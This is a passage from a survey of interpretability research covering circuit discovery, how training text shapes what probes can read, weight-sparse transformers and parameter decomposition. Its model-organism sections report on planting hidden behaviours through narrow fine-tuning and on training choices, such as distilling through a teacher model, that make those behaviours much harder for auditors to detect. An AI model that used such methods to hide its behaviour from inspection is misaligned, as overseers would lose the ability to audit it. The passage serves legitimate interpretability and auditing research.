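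The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups' circuits was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When a model has several equivalent routes for the same information, the search can keep different routes in different runs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and the tests distinguished them.

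Mahale's circuits weren't interchangeable in this way, since their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The two results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, while Mahale changed the method. Together, they mean we can't count a model's mechanisms by counting its circuits.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it preserved, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

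| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on sums | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works well on both tasks, and its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They made variants of each task, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. For addition, three of the five pairs worked both ways and two only one way. The same test on the three forms of a rule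 would show whether the parts of the model found with formulas are also enough for calculating.

It is also hard to say where one mechanism for addition ends and another begins. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied Gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked about 79,000 connections by importance, and compared the rankings. The combinations fell into about five families. Sums with a longer first number, for example, were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

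The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. Sun's five families, which look like several partial rules for addition, appear when the required correlation is 0.6. At 0.4 there is only one family, and as the requirement approaches 1, each of the 64 combinations becomes its own family.

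## How training text affects what can be read from a model

Most of the studies of arithmetic and rule editing used language models that were already trained, so they can't show how the training text affected where a rule was stored or how easy it was to find. A few groups have tested this by writing some of the training text, training models on different versions of it, and comparing what they could read from each model.

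### The same facts in one wording or several

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, which always gave these facts in that order. They trained small transformers on only these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, such as which company someone worked for, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

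A model with 124 million parameters could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, accounted for more than half of its correct answers. A model over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Changing the text worked much better:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
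|---|---|
| One, sentences in fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, same wording, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

None of these versions adds a fact, and the model and training settings stayed the same.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes at the points in a biography just before each attribute appears. When the model had trained on one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, little better than guessing. Its accuracy reached nearly 100% only at the word just before the employer's name. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right nearly every time from the first of these points, where the model had seen the person's name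 but none of the attributes.

The first model had linked the employer to all the text before it, learning something like "born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". This let it recite a biography but not answer a question that gave only a name. In another version, the birth date always came before the birth city, although the order otherwise varied. The probe predicted the city much better once the date had appeared.

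A lack of space can't explain the failure. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Specifying one of the 263 employers takes about eight bits, and specifying all the attributes of all 100,000 people takes about 4.7 million bits. At two bits per parameter, storing them would take about 2.3 million parameters, and the model had 124 million.

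Text about other people also helped. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia instead did not have this effect. The model could also learn to answer questions without reworded biographies if the training text included questions and answers about half of the people from the start. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each.

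These experiments tested facts that can't be derived from one another, such as people's employers, so they can't show whether rewording the training text would make a rule such as addition more compact. The probes also measured where in a text the information became available, not how many neurons or weights were involved. But the experiments do show that a model can reproduce its training text perfectly and still store the content in a form that is hard to read, which could also happen with a rule. The celebrity result is more relevant to rules, because the model had learned a general way of attaching attributes to names and applied it to people whose own biographies had not changed.

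### Planting a behaviour

A behaviour such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military is more like a rule, because it affects the answers to a whole class of questions. Researchers often plant such behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which uses only text about one subject. They call the resulting model a *model organism* and use it to test interpretability methods, since they know what the methods should find. *Pando* (2026) plants if-then rules in the form of small decision trees, so researchers can check exactly which conditions a method recovers.

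Narrow fine-tuning differs from how companies train their models, as Cloud and Slocum point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025). The loss is computed only on the narrow text, so most of the model's other behaviour can change without raising the loss.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Others had trained on harmful advice, on a game that involves hiding a secret word, or on lists of numbers that made the model favor cats.

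The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

in the middle layer. They then translated this direction into words in two ways. The *logit lens* applies the model's final scoring step directly to the direction, as if it came from the last layer. *Patchscope* inserts the direction into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out. Patchscope gave the clearer results. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning text. For one cake model, they included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art".

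Minder and colleagues also added the trace to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When they steered the cake model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method.

An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when it had the traces and up to five test prompts, but for only 39% without the traces, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

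The traces therefore reveal the subject of the training text much better than its content. Finding that a model learned something about baking is useful, but it isn't enough to predict that the model will recommend 450 degrees, so it is far from a readable rule.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To test this, they removed the trace by resetting the activity along its direction to its value in the original model. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, so the trace, the most readable part of the change, had been making them worse at it. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as when the researchers reset other directions.

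If narrow text causes the trace, adding unrelated text should weaken it. The researchers tested this by adding different amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, and this may explain some of the drop in readability.

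### Equally strong behaviours can differ in readability

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing models that showed a behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and the habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

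They used seven training methods. Six were fine-tuning after the model was finished, using one of three kinds of text, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text:

- *Example answers* that show the behaviour.
- *Preference pairs*, each with a better and a worse answer, from which the model learns to favour the better one.
- *Synthetic documents*, such as invented news articles, that convey the behaviour indirectly.

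The seventh method, integrated training, changed or added less than 2.5% of the preference pairs in a model's normal post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to match the strength of each behaviour across its variants. They measured strength by how often the behaviour appeared in answers to 435 relevant test prompts, and nearly all the variants were within six percentage points of the integrated one. On average, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts.

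The table gives the results for the submarine behaviour in one of the two models, OLMo 2 1B. Like Minder and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the activations of an earlier version of the model and applied the logit lens. The score is the total probability that the lens gave to relevant words among its top 100.

| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Score in the last layer | Score one layer earlier |
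|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Example answers, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Example answers alone | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

(The models trained on synthetic documents are missing because their ordinary answers already gave the behaviour away.)

In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the lowest score mentioned submarines slightly more often. The model that scores highest in the last layer scores lowest one layer earlier. What we can read therefore depends on the layer we examine as well as on how the model was trained. It also depends on having the earlier version of the model for comparison, since without the subtraction the score of 0.687 falls to about 0.00001.

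Szablewski and colleagues also used activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The integrated variants were usually among the hardest to read by this measure too. Shuffling the training examples for the cake behaviour changed the results little, so chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain the range. But the methods were generally bad at reading that behaviour, so this was a weak test.

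### Mixed, synthetic and second-hand text

Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect once the strength of the behaviour was held constant. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour much harder to read in two and much easier in two, and made little difference in four. This supports the idea that weaker learning caused part of the earlier drop in readability. But the two studies also used different behaviours, models and methods of reading, so the disagreement could have other causes.

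To test whether the source of the text mattered, Szablewski and colleagues trained the submarine models again on examples written entirely by an AI model. The first set had used questions from existing collections. At similar strengths, the models trained on fully synthetic examples were generally harder to read, though how much harder varied widely.

Both sets were partly synthetic, because an AI model had rewritten the answers in the first set to include submarines. The comparison therefore does not show that synthetic text hides behaviours. The amount of training also differed. When trained on example answers without unrelated text, the first model saw 1,040 examples and the second saw 2,688, at a higher learning rate. The researchers have not identified which feature of the text made the difference.

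Szablewski and colleagues' October 2026 revision adds a third kind of training text, the answers of a model that already has the behaviour. They trained a "student" on the answers of a "teacher" built from a different base model. With activation oracles, the AI investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original model organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the students, even though the students showed the behaviour about as often. The researchers suggest that the original training text had an unnatural style that left its own traces in the models, while the students' training text contained the behaviour only within a model's ordinary way of writing.

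The matched models may also have behaved differently in ways that a single rate doesn't capture. The researchers raise this possibility in their summary of the first version of the study, *The model organism lottery*.

### When fine-tuning damages the model

Fine-tuning can also make a model harder to read by damaging its other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models. The logit lens tended to reveal the planted behaviour better in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also used preference pairs to retrain 80 models that had learned *Pando*'s decision rules. The rules tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities improved most.

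This complicates the link between narrow text and readability, because narrow training can leave an obvious trace and also do damage associated with poorer readings. The relationship between preserved abilities and readability also varied in direction in a third set of models, which had learned to give biased answers to medical questions. Models with a racial bias were easier to read if they had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), while models with a gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These are all correlations, and Wang, Bau and Wallace do not claim that preserving a model's abilities makes it more readable.

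Mixing in ordinary conversations had the side effect of making the medical models use more bullet points, because the conversations contained many. In one set, 11.1% of the written reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% in the original model. Without the conversations, these models had almost no readable trace in the middle layer, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave one. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore advise against mixing in conversations without a specific reason, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible.

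### Four things that "data quality" can mean

"Better data" can refer to at least four properties of a text collection:

- *Correctness:* whether its statements and answers are right.
- *Variety:* how many different forms the same content takes.
- *Quantity:* how many examples there are, and how often the model sees them.
- *Narrowness:* how much the examples have in common that other text lacks.

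The amount, variety, breadth and accuracy of training text can vary separately. The reworded biographies are varied in wording but narrow, since every text is a biography. A collection of documents about baking at 450 degrees can be large and varied, but it is still wrong and narrow.

*Correctness* has a clear effect in modular addition, where wrong labels add exceptions to the rule, but it is little help in predicting how readable a planted behaviour will be. The word game left readable traces even though its training text contained no false claims. Harmful text can also produce a simple change. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on different narrow sets of harmful examples developed the same direction for general misbehaviour. This direction described much of what had changed in the models and could be used to control the misbehaviour.

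Training on text that developers would normally filter out can make a model's features easier to separate. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Models trained on more toxic text initially produced more toxic output, but their internal features for toxicity were less entangled with other features, and the toxicity was easier to remove afterwards. Too much toxic text could make it harder to remove again. Toxic text is not necessarily false, so this is evidence about the effects of filtering, not about the effects of training on incorrect text.

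*Variety* made the biggest difference in the biographies, where repeating the same wording hundreds of times did not make up for a lack of it. *Quantity* matters for rules because a network can need a critical number of examples before a general rule becomes more efficient than memorising. The effect of quantity is hard to isolate in the planted behaviours. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer narrow documents weakened both the trace and the false beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the number of examples to match the behaviours. For the submarine model trained only on preference pairs, 368 examples were enough, while the integrated one was trained on 385,283, of which about 7,000 contained the behaviour.

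*Narrowness* is the property most directly linked to readable traces. In the last layer of the submarine models, narrower text made the behaviour easier to read without making it stronger. The score there was 0.687 for the model trained only on example answers and 0.162 for the model trained on text that was half unrelated, though the two mentioned submarines about equally often. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace in the tests by Minder and colleagues.

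### What remains untested in full-scale pretraining

Real language models learn arithmetic and grammar from pretraining on trillions of words, under conditions very different from those in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, but only on biographies and questions about them. Szablewski and colleagues changed only post-training, in models of about a billion parameters. They expect behaviours learned earlier to be harder to detect, because the relevant examples would be spread more thinly and mixed with everything else the model learns, but they have not tested this. The toxicity experiment did change pretraining, but it studied one kind of content rather than a rule with a known correct answer.

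These experiments also dealt mainly with activations. None measured whether a rule learned from better text depends on fewer weights, or on weights that can be described more briefly. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain several full-size models on collections that differ in only one of the four properties, check that the models follow the same rule equally well, and then compare the weights it depends on in each model.

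## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

Limiting the connections a model can use is a more direct way to make it store its rules compactly than changing the training text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights set to exactly zero. In an ordinary (dense) model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the sparse models as having many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in hundreds of unrelated rules.

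### Keeping only the largest weights

After each ordinary step of gradient descent, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the rest to zero. It still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough. Training begins with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

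The models' activations were also sparse, and in most places in the network only a quarter of them could differ from zero. A separate dense table recorded which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights did not have to. The training text was Python code written by earlier OpenAI models, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple text would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they did not test how much it helped.

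### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Four of them were:

| Situation | The model has to choose between |
|---|---|
| A string is open | A closing single quote and a closing double quote |
| A list is open | One closing bracket and two |
| A variable holds either a set or a string | ".add" and "+=" |
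| A loop has just begun | "in" for a "for" loop and a colon for a "while" loop |

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activity over the training text. They then trained only the switches, to minimize both the task loss and the number of active nodes. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which a model would get by always giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

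At every level of task loss the researchers tried, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Gradient descent trained both kinds of model, so it can learn a rule using fewer connections than it uses in a dense model. However, the smaller circuits needed an explicit limit on the number of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues found that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. The model could still do a task when they froze everything outside its circuit, but performed far worse when they froze only the circuit. They then chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one by hand.

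### Closing a quotation mark

The smallest of the three circuits has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It decides how to close a string that began with a single or double quote:

1. The embedding puts single quotes on one channel of the residual stream and double quotes on another.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer turn these into two new signals. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the quote is. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
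3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal from there.
4. A positive value raises the score for a double quote, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

This description is about as short as one of MYCIN's rules, and we can use it to predict what should happen if we change a part. For example, reversing the type signal should make the model choose the wrong quote. The researchers checked their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations by hand.

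The parts of this circuit also connect to the rest of the model. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text. Gao and colleagues still think 41 edges is few enough that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing lists has seven nodes and four edges in its simplified form. It has to distinguish a flat list, which needs one closing bracket, from a list inside another list, which needs two.

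An opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Because the circuit uses an average where it should count, the researchers could predict when it would fail. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 to the total and the threshold is 0.15 (both numbers are invented):

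| Code so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

Both failures occurred in practice. An opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When Gao and colleagues lengthened nested lists to as many as about 70 elements, the depth signal weakened and the full, unpruned model began to close them with only one bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar average, though other mechanisms could cause the same mistake.

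The description correctly predicted errors on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it. A rule like "the model counts brackets" would not have predicted these errors.

The count of seven nodes understates the circuit's size. To get it that small, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened two signals to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

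The researchers could explain only part of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

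But the pruned circuits did not always work the way the full model did. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with meaningless ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still produced a circuit that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

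Pruning can create a behaviour that the full model lacks, because it removes some influences while isolating others. Suppose one node makes "is" more likely after a male name and another makes it less likely by the same amount. The full model never outputs "is" there, but the pruned model will if we delete the second node.

A second task shows how this can lead to a wrong explanation. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gave the right answer. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed only this opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so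 it could not have been relying on that rule.

Drori attributes these problems to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori froze deleted nodes at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average value, but suspects that using the average would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggested a harder test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off.

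This objection applies less to the failure on long lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the full model, than to the sixteenfold difference in size, which depends entirely on pruning. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the activity of irrelevant nodes with their activity on randomly chosen text instead of an average.

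### When does a single weight matter?

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore started from single weights instead of tasks, and looked for a short description of when each weight matters across ordinary training text.

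They first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. An AI model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small computer programs, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

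recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the description applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They calculated the *inverse* in the same way, with the weight active only where the description does *not* apply. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so its score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because the description "always" would otherwise get a perfect score.

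The researchers tested the descriptions on new text, including ten separate samples. A weight counted as robustly explained only if its average score was high enough and reliably above what an unexplained weight would get. The sample covered nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers of four models:

| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained on new text | Robustly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
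| Sparse Python model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they had the same design and training text. Using a different AI model to write the descriptions changed the four models' rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

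Part of the difference may arise because almost no single weight in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and weights with small effects were the hardest to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects were robustly explained. A group of weights in a dense model could still have a clear role that this test would miss.

Describing single weights can add detail to a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly for numbers and could be labeled "detects digits", but the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights are more specific. For example, some weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits.

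The rules are in the nonzero weights, and even in the better of the two sparse models, 85% of these had no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of a sparse model's parameters are still easy to understand, because the zero weights need no explanation. The descriptions specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all of them concern the current token or its neighbours, and none refers to something like being inside an open string, which the quotation-mark circuit tracks. Some weights may lack a robust description only because their roles can't be expressed in these terms.

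### More room for the same number of weights

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but made it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the model's size could offset this loss. They compared models with about 10 million to 1 billion total weights, of which 0.9 million to 14.8 million were nonzero. When they made the model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank.

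If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, a wider model has fewer of them per neuron. A million nonzero weights average 100 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only 10 across 100,000. A wider model also has more possible connections, so training can select more useful ones.

Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. At least for these models, this counts against the idea that a rule is spread out simply because the network is undertrained.

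Extra neurons alone may not help much either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories, and their main model allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test how well a neuron could be understood, they had an AI model describe it from the passages that activated it most. The AI model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in other passages, where guessing would be right half the time.

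| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer | 86.6% |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Dense, fewer neurons, same loss as the sparse model | 60.5% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the limit on activity, not from having more neurons. Adler and colleagues' small network for recognising pairs had similarly shared neurons between pairs, even though it had enough for each pair to have its own.

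Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. They also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. This is direct evidence of superposition in a model of simple, ordinary language.

They also found small circuits. In 14 of 15 additional examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction, and the median was 12 neurons. But each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. The connections between the neurons remain dense, so knowing which neurons are active doesn't give a short list of weights.

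### Cutting a rule out of an ordinary network

Training an ordinary network and then deleting everything a rule doesn't need would take less compute. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether this works. Their small networks received strings of zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions was odd or even. Extra inputs specified which positions to use. The two main skills, A and B, used different positions, and each combined three simpler skills.

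The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least for skill A, then briefly retrained the network on A to repair the damage. This would have removed skill B if the two skills had used separate neurons. But in many networks, some of B survived even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing A. In some networks, depending on the random starting weights, the skills were separate enough for B to disappear.

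They then added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5λ to the loss. Ordinary weight decay pulls less on a neuron's weights as they shrink, so they rarely reach zero. This penalty, called the *group lasso*, keeps pulling on the neuron as a whole with the same strength. If the neuron doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset that pull, all its weights go to zero together.

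After 10,000 more training steps with this penalty, the network in the main example could keep skill A with more of its neurons removed, and brief retraining could no longer recover skill B. These steps used only examples of A, and the penalty and the narrow data removed B from the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalty can separate two skills into different neurons while keeping both skills.

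Training a network only on the desired skill does not always work. In a related task, the desired skill combined four simpler ones. When the training data included the simpler skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined skill, compared with none of 40 when the data contained only examples of the combined skill.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, down to a model for Python code. They deleted feed-forward neurons either at random or starting with those estimated to be least important for Python. After moderate retraining, the two versions performed equally well. If the model had a separate set of Python neurons, these estimates did not identify it. They judged each neuron separately, so a better method might still find one.

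### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply full blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a table don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also wastes computation because the program still has to calculate gradients for the zeroed weights, and many neurons stop activating.

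Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect such models to match the most capable dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still reports the same limit. Llama3-8B, one of the models in the arithmetic studies, has over 500 times the 14.8 million weights in Gao and colleagues' largest comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small sparse models.

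### From sparse models to dense ones

If dense models use circuits similar to those in sparse models, a small sparse model could help explain a dense one. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model and connected the two with *bridges* before each attention or feed-forward layer. Each bridge has one part that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that converts them back. Training rewarded the connected models for matching the dense model's predictions when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

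The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote and set the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Setting a channel to its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

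These tests show that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form the sparse model can help us find. They don't show that the dense model copies this information in the same few steps, because the researchers changed its activations but did not trace its weights. The researchers also chose the two channels by hand, and the sparse model was trained to match this dense model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new sparse model from scratch. They replace each dense table of weights, W, with the product of two sparse tables, A and B:

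W ≈ AB

This adds a set of units in the middle of the table. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, so researchers can switch it off as they would a neuron.

All 48 tables of weights in GPT-2 Small's attention and feed-forward layers were replaced, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. After these weights were trained further, the model's loss was 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the replacement.

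On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size and quality. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so those circuits were not necessary. The circuits in the replacement still passed the test. This comparison is only a partial test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because the sparse model had just 68% or so of its weights set to zero and no limit on its activations.

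Smaller circuits also have to be interpreted before we can read a rule from them. For a task that involves comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units in GPT-2 Small. Judging by the text that activated them most, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. In the largest model they tested, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B, they again found smaller circuits than rival methods did, but they replaced only one table of weights and left the rest of the model dense.

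## Splitting an ordinary model's weights into parts

Yan and colleagues replaced a dense model's weights to make its circuits smaller. *Parameter decomposition* is a search for a better way to divide up the weights without changing them. A rule that seems to involve thousands of weights might consist of a few parts, each spread across many weights.

### One table, two ways to split it

The simplest part of a table of weights is a *rank-one piece*, which consists of two lists of numbers. One list, v, gives the mixture of inputs that the piece reads, and the other, u, gives the pattern of outputs that it writes. Multiplying every number in u by every number in v produces a table as large as the original. A decomposition writes the original table as a sum of these:

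W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

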